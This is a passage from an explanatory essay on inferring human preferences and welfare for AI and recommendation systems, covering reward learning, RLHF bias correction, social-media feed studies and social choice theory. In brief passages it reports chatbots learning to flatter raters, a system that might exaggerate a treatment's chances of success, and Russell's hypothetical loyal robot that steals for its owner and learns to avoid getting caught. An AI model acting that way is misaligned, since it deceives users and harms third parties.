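One reply is to learn how people err instead of assuming it. If we already know someone's goal, we can learn from their behaviour how they pursue it. Schwarzer and colleagues collected examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, then trained a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it at a target, but the demonstrations showed an arm only gesturing, by reaching towards the target without picking anything up. On a scale where 1 means reaching the target and 0 means getting no closer to it, robots trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored 0 or below. In simpler tasks, the method also coped with demonstrators that consistently headed for the wrong place.

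This works because the researchers set the rewards themselves. An experimenter could pay human participants for points in a game and treat the points as their goal, but this assumes that the participants want the points and don't, say, mainly want to go home. Schwarzer and colleagues' proof that the method approaches the best possible inference also assumes that people behave the same way when the method is used as they did in training. The normative assumption is therefore that people make the same kinds of mistakes about careers and marriages as they do in tasks with known goals. Testing that would require already knowing what people want from a career or a marriage.

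Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the logistic model but lower *b* for choices that look like mistakes. A language model estimates the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the reward model then uses

$$b=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which *b* falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. A choice with *b* near 0 has almost no influence on training. The researchers used questions designed to provoke 29 known biases, with simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A chatbot trained with a constant *b* gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when *b* varied. Without any of this training it had scored 42.4%. The gains depended on the judge. They exceeded 80 percentage points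 for every bias that the judging model detected with more than 85% accuracy, and were at most 1 point for the four biases on which it was close to guessing.

Some mistakes in reasoning can be proved. In one well-known puzzle, most people say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. There is no such proof that a man who avoids the dentist is making a mistake rather than acting on a preference. If a language model judges which it is, its idea of what counts as a bias is a normative assumption. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting the model overrule what people explicitly say risks paternalism. Even a preference that has been correctly adjusted for bias might not be good for the person who has it.

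Sometimes people choose badly only because they are still finding out what they like. A viewer who tries westerns and comedies before settling on thrillers doesn't want an equal mix of the three. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse two kinds of learner in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The first is known only to improve, in the sense that its average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that this learner's latest choice is the best one will do almost as well as the learner, but in general can't find out anything more. For example, someone who always picks thrillers might like comedies just as much or hate them.

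The second kind of learner follows the logistic rule, using estimates of their own utilities that gradually become accurate. This learner keeps choosing lesser options some of the time, at rates that depend on the options' utilities. An observer can therefore recover all the gaps in utility by counting the choices and applying the formula, and the average error shrinks with more observations. The guarantee requires the observer to know *b*, covers only options the learner has tried, and weakens when some options are very rare. Both analyses assume that people's choices get closer to what they value over time, which is plausible for films but doubtful for slot machines.

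### Asking, and acting without an answer

Asking people questions can help fill gaps in what their behaviour shows. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that works out which aspects of a task a person taught poorly and asks about those. For example, someone showing the robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people. The robot then discards what it had inferred about distance from people, shows two routes that differ in that distance, and asks the person to compare them with it in mind. In simulations without this explanation of what to compare, the targeted questions improved the robot's score by an average of 13.0% over a standard method after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the targeting and the explanations each helped significantly.

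The researchers had told those participants what goal to teach the robot, so the study tested whether people can convey a goal, not whether a robot can discover one. The method also assumes that its list of relevant features is complete and that people attend only to the feature the robot names. In simulations where only one feature was poorly taught, the explanations improved the results at first and then made them worse, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant said they liked doing that balancing themselves.

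Asking people what they value also assumes that they answer sincerely. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the same answers could come from a person who always says the opposite of what they want. Almost everyone would reasonably reject that account of a cooperative participant, but rejecting it relies on a normative assumption.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function that fits the data instead of trying to find the one true function. They then choose the action or estimate with the smallest worst-case error. In their example, they estimate how strongly a simulated person prefers one way of driving along a road to another. The true figure is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback leave values from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. They choose the midpoint, 0.2, which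 can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking one of the fitting reward functions arbitrarily could produce an error of 1.64. Knowing the size of the possible error is useful, but here it is large. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't even settle which way of driving the person prefers.

The designer can apply the same method to Ana. If the designer is sure that her *b* is between 1 and 2, her gap is between 1.95 and 3.89. The cautious estimate is 2.92, with an error of at most 0.97. That is just below Ben and Carl's combined 3.04, so using the cautious estimate would be enough to switch the flat from 21 degrees to 18. If the designer also allows that *b* could be −1, the gap could be anywhere from −3.89 to 3.89, and the cautious estimate is zero. Someone must therefore decide which accounts of Ana to take seriously before the method can give a useful estimate. Lazzati and Metelli's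 set of fitting reward functions likewise depends on whether the analyst treats people as optimal, nearly optimal or logistic. If the analyst rules out nothing, caution offers little protection. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any course of action, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

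## Is what people choose good for them?

Suppose the designer has settled all this, and the controller has an exact measure of how strongly Ana prefers 21 degrees. She likes to be warm while she reads in the evening, but she sleeps badly at that temperature and blames her mattress. The controller may be making her life worse by giving her what she prefers.

### Rival targets

A system meant to raise people's welfare needs a measure of it. Philosophers and economists have proposed five main candidates, and each would require the system to collect different data.

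| Target | Data needed | Setting for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Her choices | 21 |
| Corrected preferences | Her choices, plus an estimate of what she would choose if she knew why she sleeps badly | 18, if knowing would change her mind |
| Experienced well-being | Frequent reports of how she feels | Whichever feels better over the evening and the next day |
| Life satisfaction | Her rating of her life as a whole | Unclear, because a thermostat hardly affects the rating |
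| Objective goods | A list of what is good for people, and records of how much of it she has | 18, if the list gives enough weight to sleep |

Economists usually work with actual preferences. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for keeping psychology and brain data out of economics, treat welfare as simply what people would choose for themselves. There is also a practical case for this, because Ana knows more about her life than her landlord does, and people who claim to know better are often wrong or have interests of their own. But her choice of 21 is based on a false belief about her mattress.

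John Harsanyi, the economist who proved the theorem about weighted sums, counted only corrected preferences. These are what a person would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Nobody observes such a person, so a system would have to predict what they would want.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived the older idea that welfare is the sum of how good or bad each moment feels. In 1993 he and his colleagues had 32 people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one. A choice model would therefore give the longer trial a higher utility, although it contains all the pain of the shorter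 one and more. But people also care about things other than how each moment feels, including what they will remember. By the time of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman had concluded that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want.

The economist Richard Layard and his colleagues argue that governments should aim for life satisfaction, which surveys measure by asking people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10. Each person applies their own standard, so no official has to decide what a good life contains. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten things that every person should be able to do or have, including bodily health, friendship and play. She proposes them as political entitlements rather than a complete theory of welfare, but a designer could use them as a target, much like life satisfaction.

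### Which choices count?

The most developed method for correcting preferences comes from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They start from the fact that people's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as which option is the default. Under the rule they published in 2009, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never picks B when both are available. Suppose Dina always leaves the thermostat where she finds it, at 18 degrees on some evenings and 21 on others. She could have picked either temperature each time, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

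The rule is cautious and often gives no answer, so Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their situation. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no cars and step in front of one coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit. The analyst must still decide which features of a situation are irrelevant and which choices to discard, and many cases are harder than this one.

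Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, uses a model of self-control that shows how much depends on the analyst. In a situation *s*, a person acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

$$u(s)=\lambda(s)\,u_{\text{long}}+(1-\lambda(s))\,u_{\text{short}}$$

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the influence of long-run considerations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cigarette has a long-run utility of −4 and a short-run utility of 6 for a certain smoker, and that not smoking is worth 0. At home his λ is 0.8, so the mixture comes to −2 and he doesn't smoke. In a pub, the sight of other people smoking lowers his λ to 0.3, so the mixture rises to 3 and he lights up. Two analysts could agree on every fact about him and still disagree about whether the cigarette was good for him. One who equates his welfare with the long-run utility will call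 it a mistake, while one who counts whatever he acts on will say that it did him good.

Zhu asks whether brain scans could settle such disputes. Scans could help establish that λ falls in pubs, because two models that predict the same choices may predict different brain activity. But Zhu shows that no data, from brains or behaviour, can determine which standard of welfare to use. One popular response is to let the person choose the standard. Most smokers say they want to stop, and a smoker who says so has told the analyst which of his utilities to count.

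The economist Robert Sugden doubts that there is always a true preference to recover. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued that behavioural welfare economists picture a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. A diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is there. Sugden and his co-authors see no reason why unlimited knowledge, attention and self-control would change this, since seeing the cake first made the diner want it, and wanting something is not an error of reasoning.

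If they are right, a model can't find the diner's true utility by subtracting the "bias" due to position, because no such number exists. The objection is weaker for mistakes of fact. We can say that the visitor to Britain was wrong about the traffic, and Ana about her mattress, without supposing that either has a perfectly rational agent inside them. The smoker's case falls in between. If he has tried five times to quit, we have good evidence that he wants to, but not that this wish is more truly his than his wish to smoke when he is in the pub.

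In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden himself proposes that we stop looking for true preferences and give people more opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. A landlord who followed this proposal might buy each resident a heater. But it offers little to a smoker who wants someone to take his cigarettes away.

### Wanting too little

Someone can be consistent, calm and free of obvious error, and still want very little because they have never had the chance of more. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where a public health institute surveyed people in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only about one widow in forty did, although Sen held that the widows were worse off. A planner who allocated doctors by reported health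 would have sent nearly all of them to the widowers.

Nussbaum describes the similar case of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The men earned more and, unlike the women, could move up to better jobs. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. A system learning from her choices would get no sign that anything was wrong.

The widows may instead have felt ill and kept quiet because complaining was useless or unwelcome. If so, the problem is one of inference, and better questions might solve it. But if they had come to expect so little that their condition seemed normal, even perfect inference would only reproduce their low expectations.

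Adaptation isn't always bad. A man who loses his sight and comes to prefer concerts to films has adapted well, and it would be wrong to discount his love of music. To tell his case from Jayamma's, we need some idea of what people ought to have, and a list of objective goods provides one. But whoever applies the list may have to overrule what Jayamma says about her own life, which risks paternalism.

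### What clicks teach an algorithm

On social media, people can make choices within seconds that aren't good for them. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) explains why a more accurate algorithm won't necessarily fix this. It describes a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, and so has been buying only a few small bags. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry starts ordering large ones, and soon the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

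The pantry predicts behaviour very well, but its designers wanted to know what the owner would like to eat on reflection, and they had no data on that. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to the state of mind that produced it. As with Xing's inattentive raters, more data of the same kind would not help. An algorithm that predicts clicks has the same problem, since people click on impulse as well as out of interest.

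Their real-world example is an audit of Facebook. The news feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts from friends of another religion (Hindu or Muslim) lower in India. Yet users said they valued those posts as much as posts from friends in their own group. The feature that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show this pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

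Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users about what they want, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying the result to everyone. Platforms could also give more weight to deliberate acts, such as finishing an article, than to clicks. Zhao and colleagues present their software for inferring motives as another remedy.

Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Sugden could fairly ask why the deliberate choice should take priority. There is a decent answer for the pantry, because its owner had already compromised between the two wishes by buying small bags. The pantry's designers could have learned from that compromise without any theory of a true self.

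### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between what people engage with on Twitter and what they say they want to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, ranked by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because everyone judged both sets, differences between people could not explain the results.

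People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Time spent was therefore a misleading measure of what users wanted from political content, but the audit doesn't show that they disliked the feed as a whole.

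Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. On Facebook, users had shown less favouritism by race and religion in what they said they wanted than in what they clicked on. In politics, though, people seem to favour their own side even on reflection. A larger pool of tweets might have given a different result, since it could have included more civil tweets from opponents. The participants also never used the reordered feeds, so the audit can't show whether anyone would have been better off with one.

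*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring welfare. The researchers built recommenders that followed either people's actual preferences or the preferences they would ideally like to have, and tested them on 6,488 people. The ideal version got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and thought their time was better spent. Feeling better off is evidence of being better off, though Sen's widows are a reason not to treat such reports as conclusive.

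In later experiments, people shaped the ranking themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave users of X (formerly Twitter) sliders for up to 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The software multiplied each score by the weight the user had set for that value, from −1 to 1, and ranked posts by the total. The new order had almost no correlation with X's own (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). When asked to pick out the feed that followed their sliders, 250 participants were right 63.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

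People can recognise a feed without benefiting from it. A nurse may value caring above everything else and still want football results after a shift. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the values people hold may differ from those they want to see in their feeds.

People also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for and which posts would help or spoil it. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% the one built from their description. People who got similar instructions but no interviewer split about evenly. The experiment can't show whether the interviewer drew out wishes people already had or helped to form them. *Understanding the Gap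 Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) adds that some users can't reliably recognise content that matches what they say they want.

What people want can also change as they use a feed. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, on 15 people over ten days. For one group, the extension asked about their preferences as they scrolled. It then simulated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm, and added or removed videos directly. The other group could state preferences and start the same steering, but they were not prompted to and seldom did. Videos that people said they wanted made up 49.3% of the feed in the prompted group and 20.3% in the other. The prompted group revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 in the other group. Some of the gap in wanted videos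 may therefore reflect people adjusting their stated wishes to what they were already watching, and 15 people are too few to estimate the gap reliably.

### Whose aspirations?

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) extends the argument from feeds to AI in general. People say they want a chatbot to be accurate and honest, but when they rate its answers they tend to reward agreement and flattery, so a system trained on those ratings learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan therefore want developers to train AI for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that user approval cannot override. For example, an assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial. Within those limits, it would adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements about values.

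They apply the same reasoning to whole societies. In one international survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard this tolerance of bribery as a sensible adaptation to corrupt institutions, much as Sen might, and they argue that an AI matched to local preferences would help keep those institutions corrupt. They also warn that a system aiming only at good outcomes might learn to exaggerate a treatment's chances of success, because hopeful patients take their medicine. They therefore make honesty a fixed limit rather than one more consideration to weigh.

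One objection is that somebody has to pick the aspirations. Many people aspire to piety or to national greatness, and neither is on Kazeev and Phan's list. They reply that we can check each item on the list against something other than popular opinion. For instance, we can check accuracy against the facts and competence against results. This explains how to measure accuracy, but not why it should always take priority over, say, comfort. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence belongs to a particular tradition, and they propose that developers publish the limits with their reasons and let affected communities challenge them. They also fairly point out that training on ratings doesn't avoid the choice, because a company still decides whose ratings to collect.

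Competence also depends on a goal, and Kazeev and Phan leave the goal to the user. An accurate and honest controller could tell Ana that the heat is spoiling her sleep, but she or someone else would still have to decide whether a warm evening is worth a bad night.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested feeds whose goals came from researchers instead of users. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted material such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and Stray and colleagues found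 no effect on their well-being. Any benefit was mainly to political life, and the users had not chosen that goal for their feeds.

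## Can different people's utilities be compared and added up?

Anyone who thinks that reducing political hostility was worth making feeds slightly worse has weighed a loss to some people against a gain to others. The controller in the flat also has to weigh gains and losses between Ana, Ben and Carl every evening, however it defines what is good for them.

### One record, two winners

If the controller adds up the gaps from the choice model, 21 degrees wins by 3.89 to 3.04. Suppose the designer first rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their least favourite setting to 1 for their favourite. Each resident then has a gap of 1, and 18 degrees wins by 2 to 1, although the residents and their choices have not changed.

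We can't tell from the record of people's choices which scale is right, because the logistic formula measures each gap in utility relative to that person's own noise, the moods and accidents that sometimes lead them to choose the other option. Adding the raw gaps gives extra influence to people who choose consistently. Rescaling gives extra influence to people who care little, because it makes a mild preference count as much as a desperate one. Companies that train a reward model on many people's judgments also have to choose how to scale them.

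Rescaling can also make the controller's choice depend on an option it would never pick. Suppose the landlord adds a 30-degree setting that is nobody's favourite. Ben and Carl hate it, so it becomes the bottom of their scales, and 21 degrees, which used to score 0 for each of them, might now score 0.7. Ana still likes 18 least. The total for 21 degrees rises from 1 to 2.4 while the total for 18 stays at 2, so the controller switches to 21.

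Health economists avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) explains that the usual measure gives death a value of 0 and perfect health a value of 1 for every survey respondent. The scale doesn't depend on which options are available, but it assumes that the difference in utility between death and perfect health is the same for everyone.

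People compare utilities all the time without any such scale. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which friend would enjoy it most. This question compares gains in utility, whereas asking which friend is worst off compares levels, and a person might be able to answer one without the other. Utilitarianism requires comparing gains and losses, while the philosopher John Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off requires comparing levels, at least if we measure how badly off people are by their utility.

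Harsanyi's account of how such comparisons could be true or false is that people differ for reasons. If *R* stands for everything about a person that shapes their tastes, including genes, education and experience, then one function *V* gives anyone's utility in any situation:

$$U_i(A)=V(A_i,R_i)$$

Here *A*ᵢ is what person *i* has in situation *A*. Nobody knows what *V* looks like, and Harsanyi expects us to make serious errors, especially about people from other cultures, but such errors don't make our judgments meaningless. A harder case for him is people who claim to love a kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, since he may be unable to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. Evidence beyond the thermostat record might help a controller estimate *V* for warmth, but someone would first have to decide how much lost sleep is as bad as a given amount of shivering.

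### What Harsanyi proved

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities up. It concerns gambles as well as certain outcomes, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, which means that some set of utilities exists for which the person ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability.
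2. The overall ranking, which says which gambles are better all things considered, obeys the same theory.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking is a ranking by a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights.

To see why, we can plot each gamble as a point whose coordinates are the expected utilities it gives to each person. By the third premise, two gambles at the same point are equally good overall, so a gamble's overall value depends only on its point. If a fair coin decides which of two gambles to take, then under expected utility theory the coin toss has a point halfway between their points and an overall value halfway between their overall values. If the coin is biased, both are averages weighted by its probabilities.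 Only a linear function behaves this way, so overall value is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant. The weights are positive because a gain to one person without a loss to anyone else must raise the overall value.

The economist Peter Diamond questioned Harsanyi's second premise in 1967. Suppose the landlord has one spare heater, and giving it to Ben would be as good as giving it to Carl. On Harsanyi's premises, tossing a coin is no better than giving the heater straight to Ben, though many people would find the toss fairer. A defender can reply that if Carl minds losing without a toss, his utility should already include that.

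Because the theorem leaves the weights open, it is almost no help in choosing the flat's temperature, even if we accept every premise. With only two settings, any pair of numbers that puts 21 above 18 represents Ana's ranking of gambles equally well, so some positive weights favour 21 and others favour 18. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a moral judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected. But someone who imagines this still has to compare being Ana at 18 degrees with being Ben at 21, which is the comparison we were trying to make. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

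Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection. The utilities in the theorem come from rankings of gambles, so they need not measure amounts of well-being. Suppose 19 degrees gives Ana a quarter of the benefit of moving from 18 to 21. Because she dislikes risk, a certain 19 is as good to her as a coin toss between 18 and 21. Under expected utility theory, 19 is then halfway up her utility scale. Her utility is the square root of her benefit. If everyone is like her, adding up utilities means adding up the square roots of people's benefits, which favours the badly off and isn't utilitarianism.

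Greaves replies that the objection assumes a fact that may not exist. Early utilitarians spoke of amounts of well-being without saying what would make one gain twice as large as another, and several scales fit what they said. If so, no prior fact determines whether 19 degrees gives Ana a quarter of the benefit or half, and Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale based on gambles. Greaves concludes that the dispute is mostly about the meaning of a word. That may be right, but the meaning a designer adopts can still change who gets the heating. The controller's utilities also come from how often people lapse, not from gambles, so Harsanyi's theorem gives no special reason to add them.

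### When people disagree about the facts

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that the third premise, which only requires us to respect unanimity, conflicts with a fixed weighted sum when people hold different beliefs. For example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

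If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and both prefer this plan. No fixed weights on their utilities can produce it. With equal weights, the robot always splits the cake, because the total is 40 rather than 30. If Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if Bob's is more than twice Alice's, he does.

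Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) prove in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that the robot must instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed, if no alternative is to look better to one owner without looking worse to the other. After a red cake, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20. When people share the same beliefs, the weights stay the same and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

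The result describes a plan that people would agree to, which may not be good for them. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the odds. Whatever the true odds are, the bet gives them an expected total of 30, and the split gives 40. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. The shifting weights would also increasingly give influence over the robot to whoever forecasts best, even if someone else needed the help more.

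### What each comparison makes possible

Kenneth Arrow proved that when a designer has only people's rankings of three or more options, no method of combining them into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The conditions are that the method works for any set of rankings, that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person's ranking always decides the group's.

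Majority voting can fail to produce a group ranking. Suppose the residents are choosing a colour for the kitchen. Ana ranks blue first, then green, then white. Ben's order is green, white, blue, and Carl's is white, blue, green. Blue beats green, green beats white, and white beats blue, each by two votes to one, so the group has no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that every other method also breaks at least one of the conditions.

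Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out is to use richer information. Which rules become available depends on what we can compare. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, list the possibilities for rules that treat everyone alike and meet Arrow's other conditions:

| What we can compare between people | Example | Scores it permits |
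|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ana prefers 21 | None |
| Levels | Ana at 18 is worse off than Ben at 21 | The lowest utility, or the highest |
| Gains and losses | Ana gains more from 21 than Ben loses | The sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Both of the above | The sum, the lowest or the highest |
| Ratios | At 18, Ana is half as well off as Ben | Any power mean, including all of the above |

We can use a rule only if it gives the same answer for every set of numbers that fits what we know. If we can compare only gains and losses, we can add 10 to all of Ana's utilities without contradicting what we know. Every option's total then rises by 10, so the ranking by sums stays the same, but Ana may no longer be the worst off. If we can compare only levels, we can replace everyone's utility with its square root. The same person is still the worst off, but the ranking by sums can reverse. In the parent's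 example, the cartoon is worth 6 to one child and 1 to the other, and the nature film is worth 3 to each, so the cartoon has the higher sum, 7 to 6. With square roots, the nature film has the higher sum, 3.46 to 3.45.

The controller belongs in the top row. Knowing the size of each person's gap relative to their own noise doesn't avoid Arrow's result, which still holds when gaps can't be compared between people. Adding the raw gaps assumes that they can be compared. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range breaks the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people value those two, which is why the 30-degree setting changed the result.

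The power means in the last row run from the sum to the minimum and beyond. For *n* people and an exponent *q*,

$$W_q=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

When *q* is 1, this is the average, which ranks options the same way as the sum. As *q* falls, low utilities count for more, and as it approaches minus infinity, only the lowest counts. The formula is undefined at *q* = 0, so the geometric mean, which depends on the product of the utilities, replaces it there. The two films tie when *q* is about 0.52, and the nature film ranks higher below that.

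Many people would want a compromise between maximising the sum of utilities and maximising the minimum, but this demands the most information. Roberts (2006) stresses in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when we can compare both levels and differences of utility, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. A compromise rule also requires a true zero, which a choice model can't supply.

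A designer who has only rankings can still do well on average by making an assumption about people. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) assume that all voters' utilities come from the same probability distribution and that no option starts with an advantage. For any finite *q*, the best rule for a large electorate then gives each option a fixed number of points for every first place, every second place and so on. To maximise the average, a second place should earn the average utility that voters get from their second choices. The assumption allows comparisons between voters that the ballots alone do not, because it treats everyone's second choice as worth the same on average. It would mislead the designer if some voters cared far more than others.

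### Monsters, Somalia and loyal machines

Russell lists two further problems for a robot that serves many people. One is the utility monster, a being that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. It gains so much more from resources than other people lose by giving them up that maximising total utility means giving it everyone else's share.

A choice model can create a utility monster by accident. If a resident never picks the option they like less, the model estimates an infinite gap between their utilities for the two options, and that resident outweighs any number of housemates. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prevent this by assuming that everyone's utility lies between the same fixed limits. This stops runaway estimates, but the sum still favours anyone who really does gain enormously more than others. Some critics think the real mistake is to add up separate people's lives as if they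 were one life. A power mean with a low exponent gives the utility monster less, but it can create a different kind. At the extreme, where only the lowest utility counts, a person who is very badly off and almost impossible to help can absorb everything that the others have above that person's level.

The other is the "Somalia problem" from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which a household robot leaves its owner to cook her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. The robot's utilitarian calculation is correct, but Russell doubts that anyone would buy it. He also rejects the obvious alternative, a robot called Robbie that is loyal only to its owner, Harriet. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, Robbie might steal for her online, and making her legally liable would only teach it to avoid getting caught. Even if it obeyed the law, it would jump queues and exploit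 every loophole at other people's expense. Russell suggests that Robbie might have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society might compensate her when Robbie helps others.

In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) replies that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal for her. The arithmetic supports him. If Robbie gives a stranger's utility a tenth of the weight of Harriet's, it will rob a stranger whenever Harriet gains more than a tenth of what the stranger loses, and it will leave for Somalia whenever someone there gains more than ten times what Harriet loses by having to cook. So partial loyalty can leave both problems in place. A reader commenting on the review suggests treating harm differently from failing to help, which would let Robbie favour Harriet without robbing anyone. A plain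 weighted sum can't do that, because it gives a stranger's loss the same weight as an equal gain that the stranger misses.

Hanson is less worried about loyal robots. He argues that if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for cheating and act together to discourage it, and we will have no more trouble than with clever human servants. This seems plausible where people own robots of similar ability. But people with no robot, or with a much weaker one, would have to rely on other people's robots to protect them.

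### Can the rule itself be learned?

Designers who don't want to choose an exponent could perhaps learn it from someone who already makes trade-offs between people. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how many examples this would take. One such case is officials deciding whether to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, which protected vulnerable people but burdened students and parents. The learning algorithm takes each person's utility from each option, along with the official's choices between pairs of options, and looks for the power mean that best fits those choices. Even one decision can narrow the range of possible exponents. If a parent counts the children equally and picks the nature film over the cartoon, the parent's exponent must be below about 0.52.

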